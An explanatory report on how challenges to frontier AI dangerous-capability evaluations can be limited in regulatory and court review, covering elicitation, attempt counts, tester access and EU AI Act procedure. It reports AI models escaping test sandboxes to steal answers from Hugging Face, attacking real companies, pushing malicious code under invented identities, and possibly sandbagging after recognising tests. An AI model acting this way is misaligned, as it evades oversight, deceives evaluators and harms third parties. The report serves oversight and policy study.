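# Limiting Challenges to Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI in Regulatory Review

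## What is being challenged, and how can a challenge be limited?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, a developer like Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In its risk assessment, the developer then reasons from these results, along with safeguards and assumptions, to a conclusion about how dangerous the model is.

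The European Union and several US states now have laws that let officials read and question that argument. Campaigners, rival companies and people who fear harm may want to question it too. The developer may also want to if an official finds the model more dangerous than the developer did. Procedural rules determine which of them gets a hearing and whether anyone may challenge the test itself or only how the developer used it.

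*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gave the idea of dangerous-capability evaluations its present shape by distinguishing what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, deception and weapons acquisition, and proposed that test results should inform or even bind decisions about training and release. Developers adopted much of this. By December 2025, twelve had published safety frameworks, which are company policies on what they test for and how they will respond to the results, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models.

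### From test to decision

Before running any tests, evaluators start with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause what harm with the model's help, and how. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these evaluations, says explicitly that "dangerous" means little without one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives a simple example, in which a moderately equipped criminal group trying to extort money from small firms uses a model to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. With the model, each step takes less skill and time, so there are more attacks and more of them succeed.

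The developer then turns the scenario into tasks it can score, which vary considerably. METR reports that Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how well it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and recording its accuracy on a public set of biology questions.

The next element is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. It matters because a low score can result from either a weak model or weak elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and worse tools than its later users will. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

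The score is then compared with a threshold, the level of capability at which the developer has said it will add protections. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test measures that directly, so the developer chooses tasks and a cutoff score, and uses that score as a proxy for the threshold.

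The developer then has to infer real-world risk, and this is the weakest step. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where the US standard for failures that would prevent continued safe flight is a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That standard limits risk directly, whereas a capability threshold is a proxy that leaves out how many attackers there are, what they want and what defenses they face. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with EU law, therefore calls for a safety margin to cover problems such as weak elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

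Safeguards and release come last. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds protections (refusal training, monitoring, restricted access, tighter security around the model), checks whether they suffice, and then decides whether to release it. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can argue that it is not capable enough to do serious harm, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls an inability argument. This argument depends almost entirely on the test, since there may be no extra safeguards to fall back on.

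### Thirty-eight out of a hundred

An invented example helps distinguish the possible objections. A developer's published framework requires extra safeguards before release if a model can solve 50 of 100 hard hacking tasks. The developer gives its new model one attempt at each task, and the model solves 38. The developer concludes that release is safe and releases the model without the extra safeguards.

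Real evaluations are more complicated, with several tests and much expert judgment, but someone who distrusts this release could challenge it in five different ways.

She could say that the developer tested the wrong risk. In the 100 tasks the model works alone, whereas the likelier danger is a criminal group using it as an assistant. On that view, the score of 38 may be accurate but of little interest. The objection has some basis in practice, since Ziosi and colleagues report that company assessments often under-investigate how much models strengthen human attackers, including cyberattackers. Outsiders also have little part in choosing the scenario. At OpenAI an internal group approves the threat models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% on third-party validation.

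Or she could say that the way the developer measured the risk is unsound, which is a methodological objection in the strict sense. A test with a single attempt per task will understate what the model can do in an attacker's hands, because a real attacker who fails once tries again. This objection holds even if the developer's staff carried out the test flawlessly.

In a third kind of challenge, the challenger accepts the method but argues that the developer misapplied it. Suppose the grading software rejected correct solutions to 14 tasks because of a formatting fault. The true score is then 52, which puts the model above the threshold. Fixing the fault and rerunning the grader would resolve this dispute without any need for a theory of evaluation.

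She might instead accept the score of 38 but deny that it shows the model is safe. Perhaps the skills needed for ten of those hard hacking tasks are enough to shut down a hospital. Buhl and colleagues make the general point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given setting and have long been used in nuclear power and aviation. A developer making a safety case has to show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework itself, including the choice of thresholds and the claim that models below them are safe enough to release. Their own sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, since such improvement could raise a score of 38 towards 50 after release.

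Finally, she could say that the developer broke its own published framework, in which it promised that an outside laboratory would repeat the test before release. No laboratory did. This challenge compares what the developer promised with what it did, without taking a view on the science. It has legal force in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Compliance doesn't guarantee safety, though, because the framework itself may be poor, and a developer can break a good one without making anybody less safe.

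The same fact can support more than one of these objections. If the framework had specified ten attempts per task, the single attempt would be a questionable way to measure, a misapplied method and a broken promise. Because the rules treat these objections differently, a well-advised objector will present the fact as whichever one is most likely to be heard.

### Regulators, tribunals and courts

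A regulator is a public body that administers a particular law. It can usually demand documents, and it may be able to grant or refuse permission or impose fines. A tribunal decides disputes under a particular law, often with specialist members and less formality than a court. The licensing boards that hear objections to US nuclear plants are an example. A court is a body of judges with wider authority. In technical matters, it often comes last and reviews whether a regulator or tribunal acted lawfully, rather than redoing the regulator's work. A person, a company or a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) can sometimes sue a developer without first going through a regulator or tribunal, and may ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop.

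Standing is the right to bring a case. Courts in the United States and the European Union generally require plaintiffs to have a sufficient personal stake, not just a belief that someone is breaking the law. In the United States, this usually means that the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury.

### Five ways to limit a challenge

Standing is the main limit on who may object, and it is hard to apply to risks that would fall on everyone. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). Their complaint concerns the possible end of humanity, but they also say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat (Head Topics, *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google,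 Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*). An organization can point to that kind of injury as its own.

Rules on timing can shut out an objection for being late or for being early. Many procedures have deadlines, and some use staged review, in which officials settle one question at each step and normally do not return to it. The result is called finality, which means that a decided question stays decided unless someone meets stated conditions for reopening it. In the example, a regulator might invite comments on the test plan in March and close the matter in April. An objector who first learns of the single attempt in June, when the developer publishes its results, has missed the stage for complaining about it. An objection can also be too early if the harm has not happened yet. Law360 ran the headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September 2026, with the answer "Not So Fast".

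Other rules limit what a challenge can be about. A tribunal may hear an argument that the developer graded 14 tasks wrongly but refuse to hear that one attempt is too few, on the ground that the regulator has already approved the method or that the law leaves the choice to the developer. SB 53 leans towards the latter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes a law under which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies verify the companies' claims about them. Verification can cover whether those practices work, so the method can still be questioned, but it is much easier to check whether a company followed its written practices than whether they were the right ones.

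Rules can also restrict the form an objection must take and the evidence it needs. They may require an objector to identify the exact passage she disputes, or attach an expert's statement, before anyone considers the merits. In March 2026, a federal judge rejected a developer's objection for vagueness, in a case about disclosing training data rather than about testing. Elon Musk's company xAI had asked the judge to block a California disclosure law, arguing partly that it would expose trade secrets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge faulted the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could draw on its own files, but an outsider who objects to the single attempt may have no access to the tasks, the prompts or the model in the form the developer tested, so a demand for specific evidence is much harder for her to meet.

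The remaining limit is how closely a court examines the regulator's decision, which lawyers call the standard of review. At one end, the judge decides afresh whether one attempt per task is enough. At the other, the judge looks only for obvious error and asks whether a reasonable regulator could have thought it was enough. A challenge based on the same evidence can succeed under one standard and fail under the other. The appeal in the xAI case involves a related choice about how strictly judges should test a law against the constitutional right to free speech. The company wants the strictest test, California wants the most lenient, and the lower court used one in between. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* expected that choice to decide the case.

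### Why limit challenges at all?

Without limits, the objector in the example could keep raising new objections. She says one attempt is too few, so the developer reruns the test with ten. She then objects to the prompts, and after that to the tools, the choice of tasks and the passing mark. She may be doing all this in good faith. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without settled best practice, in which small differences in prompting can change results, so a competent critic will nearly always find something to object to. Realistic tests are also slow and expensive. By the time the review ends, if it does, the developer has built another model and nobody uses the one under review. A rival could also keep objecting just to cause delay.

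If all the limits apply, the method can't be challenged, because the regulator approved the test plan a year ago. The objector may argue only that the developer misapplied it, and the court will look only for obvious error. Everyone confirms that 38 is less than 50, but the release passes through a developer, a regulator and a court without anyone asking whether a single attempt reveals what the model can do. This is arguably worse than no review, because people will reasonably assume that someone examined that question.

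Some limits carry much more of each danger than others. A deadline that starts when the developer publishes its results is a small burden on a diligent objector, but one that expires before the results exist can rule out the objection entirely.

### Has any tribunal ruled on an evaluation?

As of early December 2026, no tribunal appears to have ruled on whether a frontier developer's dangerous-capability evaluation was sound. The evidence for this is strongest in the United States, where lawsuits against developers are public and the press follows them closely.

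The nearest case is California's against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, which grew out of an evaluation. In July, experimental OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This could support a methodological objection, because a score that a model gets by stealing the answers does not measure what the test's designers intended, although the theft is good evidence that the model can hack.

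In the introduction to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of testing models whose dangers it understood with too little supervision and in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. This charge concerns whether the tests were safe to run, not whether their scores were sound. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The day after the filing, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that no court had ruled on the allegations.

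In September, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). If the court agreed, someone outside the company would have to decide what counts as an adequate test, and arguments about method would probably soon follow. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Examples of judges and regulators deciding whether an objection to a method deserves a hearing have to come from older fields, especially nuclear licensing.

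## Which objections to an evaluation's method could change its result?

When regulators and judges face a long list of objections, one way to pick out those that matter is to assume each objection is right and check whether the model would then fall on the other side of the threshold. This test can give different results for two objections that sound equally serious.

### One attempt or ten

In the hacking example, the developer gave its model one attempt at each of 100 tasks. The model solved 38, and the threshold was 50. Suppose the model always solves 35 of the tasks, never solves 5, and has a 5% chance of success on each attempt at the other 60. With one attempt per task, it will score 35 + 60 × 0.05 = 38 on average, as reported.

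If the model instead gets ten attempts at each task and needs only one success, its chance of failing an uncertain task every time is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It therefore has about a 40% chance of solving the task. Its average score becomes 35 + 60 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 59, which is well above the threshold even though the model has not changed. It would score at least 50 in more than 99% of runs. Even six attempts would raise the average to about 51.

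Another objector might say that 100 tasks are too few to be reliable. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of 38 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 48 for the percentage of the pool that the model would solve in one attempt. The interval is wide, but all of it lies below 50, so the objector can be right about the statistics without affecting the decision. At a score of 41 or more, the interval would include 50. Adding tasks wouldn't help her either, because it would only make the estimate of the model's one-attempt performance more precise.

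The developer can answer the complaint about attempts by pointing out that the 5% is an assumption. A model that always solves 38 tasks and never solves the other 62 would also score 38 on one attempt, and it would still score 38 after ten. The published score is consistent with either model. The developer might add that it chose the cutoff of 50 for single attempts, so ten attempts call for a higher one. That would be a good reply if the developer had written down how it arrived at 50.

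An evaluation that gives a model ten attempts also has to reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. A hacker often knows at once whether an attack has worked and can easily try again, whereas someone trying to produce a pathogen may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed. The objection that ten attempts are too few is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biology.

### How much effort is enough?

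The numbers in the example are invented, but researchers have found the same pattern in real models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

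Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, which could carry it over a threshold. At that rate, a little over five points per doubling, the model in the example would get from 38% to 50% on less than five times its original budget, with no change to the number of attempts.

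AISI's later work *More compute, more capability* measured the effect in hours, using a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes a given share of the time, here 80%. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

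A tighter spending limit can change an evaluation's result even when the amounts are small. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out cybersecurity work from start to finish. More than half of the runs with Claude Opus, an expensive model, hit the spending limit and stopped early. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 11.0% with a limit of $5 per task to 19.2% with a limit of $10.

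A bigger budget does not always produce a more dangerous result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that barely improved on a standard set of hacking problems despite a much larger token budget, perhaps because it kept trying approaches that didn't work. AISI found that on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A larger budget seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

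Some of the gains may also come from the number of attempts the tests allow. The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a model submit up to 999 answers per run and refine its answer or try a new approach between submissions. A developer could fairly argue that many real targets would lock an attacker out after far fewer attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, take the objection much further. They argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, because nobody has a principled way of knowing that the elicitation was as good as it could be. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. It exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a published benchmark. With better software around it, it exploited 71% in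 a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that, where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need only consider what people could draw out of the model. Without that limit, the possibility of better elicitation would defeat every inability argument, since a critic could always imagine some. With it, the question is whether the evaluators tried at least as hard as a plausible attacker would. That can be answered, although Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that evaluators at the time were missing abilities or whole routes of attack.

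Testers can plot the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A flat curve is stronger evidence that the test reached the model's limit, but only with the tools the testers used. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% because of better tools, not more attempts.

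Such checks need not be expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. If the tasks in the example cost about the same, ten attempts at all 100 would cost roughly $10,000. Staff time and the computers that host the tests would add to that, but a large developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford the rerun.

### What an outside tester can see

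An objector can't rerun any part of an evaluation unless the developer gives her, or someone she trusts, access to the model. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators describe this access in three levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Access level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the tester can establish |
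|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | The standing instructions given to the model, an outline of its training topics, brief statements about internal test results | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the tester's own data, adjust how it chooses words, see the probabilities behind its choices | A detailed description of the internal tests and the settings used | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and how well its safeguards stand up to attack |
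| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Full internal reports and transcripts, the design of the software around the model | Abilities that don't show up in answers, possible deliberate underperformance, and whether the developer's reported results are accurate |

AL1 is enough for the example, because making ten attempts instead of one requires only the ability to send prompts and permission to send enough of them. AL2 might make the check quicker, because the probabilities behind a model's choices give a tester more information from each attempt. AL3 would be needed only if someone suspected that the model was hiding an ability.

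The time testers get matters as much as their access. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Such a tester may report finding nothing dangerous only because she had no time to go beyond the standard tests.

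A recent case shows the value of giving testers access to a model without its safeguards, and how little time they may have to test it. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, access to its GPT-6.2 Astra model on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio's final report was due by November 13, 15 weekdays later counting both dates. OpenAI did not supply the configurations it intended to launch until November 6. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers could use versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. In one test, with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Testers who could use only the finished product would have seen it refuse every request in that test and would have missed the problem.

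The evidence for the highest level is weaker. White-box access has been most useful on open models, whose inner workings anyone can download, and as of January no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed one. It also carries the greatest risk of theft or leaks of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage this risk with controls that other industries already use, and that AL2 is readily achievable. They based the levels on public information and expert discussions rather than an experiment comparing them, so nobody yet knows how often moving from AL1 to AL2 would change a developer's conclusion.

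### When the simulation is real

The people running a test can be wrong about what they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

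Anyone reviewing these evaluations from their paperwork would have read that the models had no internet access, and the developer would have confirmed it in good faith. Even Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents. A second search narrowed roughly 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

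A fault like this can make a score too low or too high. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data. A grader who checked only whether they found it might record a failure in a run where the model had broken into a real company. Such a break-in is better evidence of hacking ability than success in an exercise. A model with an internet connection may also find tools or answers that the designers never meant it to have, which could inflate its score.

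AISI also had an incident in July 2026, although its testers had deliberately left internet access on. They ran a challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action outside the exercise against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

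In some runs during the incident, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task had no legitimate solution. If a task really is broken, no number of attempts will solve it, so the example model's failure to ever solve five of the tasks might be due more to the tasks than to the model.

An agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The calculation for ten attempts assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but here later attempts benefited from earlier ones. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the researchers deliberately passed feedback from one run to the next, and success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. A real attacker would also learn from failed attempts, so a test that allows this may be more realistic, but it needs a different calculation.

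### Models that recognize a test

A model may also look safer than it is because it detects that it is being tested. It might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

Signs that a model recognizes it is being tested are now common in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Forkast, a news site, reported that the safety lab Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra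 and Sol*.

It is harder to tell whether this affected the new model's dangerous-capability scores. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. An outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the best explanation is that the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the three organizations used different tests. Nobody has published an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

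Models also don't always recognize that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the models they examined could not reliably tell AISI's simulated scenarios from data recorded in real use. However, the report dates from April, and models are developing so quickly that its result may not hold for those released since.

In October, AISI researchers published a closer study of what had gone wrong in July, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They recreated the exercise as a simulation, gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to that point, and either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would cause harm. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave bad reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it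 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, as The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Anthropic published a parallel study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic's researchers replayed the exercise from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

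These findings make it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it knew nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one. Good behavior is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models did better in the recreated exercises, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains it. An outside objector is unlikely to prove either explanation if two expert organizations with privileged access can't agree.

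### Leaked answers, human comparisons and moving thresholds

Most of the objections so far suggest that a model is more dangerous than its score implies, but leaked test items usually suggest that it is less dangerous. If the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data, the model may remember answers that it could not have worked out. A developer whose model scored 55 would have good reason to raise this objection against a regulator who wanted extra safeguards. Evaluators can test the objection by writing new tasks of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

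A model can also look for the answers during the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Writing new tasks would not help, because the models could steal the new answers the same way. The developer would first have to block the models' access to the answers, which OpenAI says they gained through flaws in shared infrastructure.

Many evaluations depend on a comparison with people, which raises different problems. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns help beyond what 2021 tools could offer. If researchers let the comparison group use today's search engines, many of which include AI, the group will do better and the model will appear to add less. The people may also be too few or too inexperienced. In one part of the assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, only two experts judged how well the model came up with threats.

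Time horizons have the same weakness, because they depend on how long people take. AISI acknowledges that human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, and its figure of 20 hours for one simulated network is an estimate. But if every human time were double the correct figure, fixing the error would cut a 14-hour horizon to 7 hours. Cutting the token budget from 50 million to 2.5 million reduced that horizon to 2 hours. At least in this case, a reviewer who could investigate only one of these problems should choose the budget.

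A developer can also change the conclusion by changing the threshold rather than the test. In the example, ten attempts give a score of about 59. If the developer sees this score and raises the threshold from 50 to 60, the model passes. The change could be scientifically justified, since the original threshold may have assumed a single attempt, but a reviewer would want to know whether the developer had that reason before it saw the score. Researchers have therefore proposed that developers declare their assumptions in advance.

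Real frameworks leave plenty of room for such changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so a company's standard could slip without any change to the text of its framework.

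OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework shows how difficult it can be to judge a change from outside. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reduced its capability levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. It said it would track risks that met five criteria, including being severe and measurable, and would handle persuasion through other policies. That may well be sensible, but it also means that a model's skill at persuasion, however great, no longer triggers the framework's safeguards.

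### How could a reviewer settle each objection?

A reviewer can settle some of these objections from documents alone. She can calculate the confidence interval for a score of 38 out of 100, and she can find out when a developer changed its threshold by comparing dated versions of the framework. Test records should show how many attempts the model had, how often it ran out of budget, how long outside testers had access and who took part in a human comparison. In most of these cases, though, the records show only that a weakness exists. For example, a reviewer who knows that the model had one attempt still can't tell whether it would score 38 or 59 with ten.

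If an objection concerns a small token budget, suspected leaks or broken tasks, someone has to run the test again to find out whether the result would change. The rerun would need a larger budget, new tasks or a repaired environment, respectively. For faults in the environment, someone also has to read the transcripts, since the written description may be wrong. A hacking test might take days to repeat. A poor human comparison takes much longer to fix, because researchers have to recruit new participants and may have to train them.

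Researchers cannot yet determine whether a model is holding back because it recognizes a test. They can look for signs in its written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always include what influences the model. Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help. When Anthropic tried this on Mythos 5, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements about its situation differed from its internal state. Researchers also cannot rule out the existence of a better elicitation method, or derive from test scores alone how much risk the public should accept. An objector who must prove such points will therefore always lose, while requiring the developer to disprove them will block every release that relies on an inability argument.

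## What can be contested when the European Commission reviews a model?

In the European Union, a dispute about a developer's tests goes first to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against companies that develop general-purpose models. The Act lets developers release models without official approval, but the Commission can investigate when it has doubts about a developer's compliance or a model's risks. It has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains much of the procedure. It came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

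Under the Regulation, a developer can argue almost anything in its defense, including that the Commission's own test was unsound. But the Regulation limits when the developer can make its argument, how long the argument can be, and how much of the evidence the developer can see. Most people outside the company have no formal way to object.

### How good does a test have to be?

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns, including cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Developers must evaluate these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't specify how many attempts a model should get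 or what score is too high. An objection to a developer's methods therefore becomes an argument about whether they fell short of the state of the art.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to work as hard at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the threat scenario would, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office is still deciding who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a plan to score evaluators on their skills and on their financial, managerial and operational independence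 from the developer.

Signing the code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show that their own approach is adequate.

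If the developer in the hacking example signed the code, it accepted that the test should match what a real attacker would do, so the two sides argue about whether one attempt per task meets that standard. If it didn't sign, it can propose a different standard, but it has to defend both the standard and the test. Signing may also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when setting it.

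### Questions before tests

Most disagreements will probably start in private conversations, and many will be settled there. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough. In such a dialogue, a developer might persuade the AI Office that one attempt per task is sufficient, and nobody outside would learn that the question had come up.

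The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. In the example, such a request would be enough to establish that the model had only one attempt at each task.

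The AI Office can also hold a structured dialogue before it requests information, access to a model or safety measures. In the dialogue before access, it can ask about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. That gives the developer its best opportunity to explain why it tested as it did, and perhaps to influence how the Commission will test. But the developer can't insist on a dialogue, because the AI Office decides whether to hold one.

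The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, and *AI Round-Up*, by Wright (2026), also a lawyer, both give this date. Mondaq gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

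The Commission sent some of these requests to developers of the most advanced models, whom it did not name. It asked them about security, monitoring after release and, most relevantly here, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, a developer that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that one too.

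On Friday, November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to say what they had since changed in their risk assessments. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

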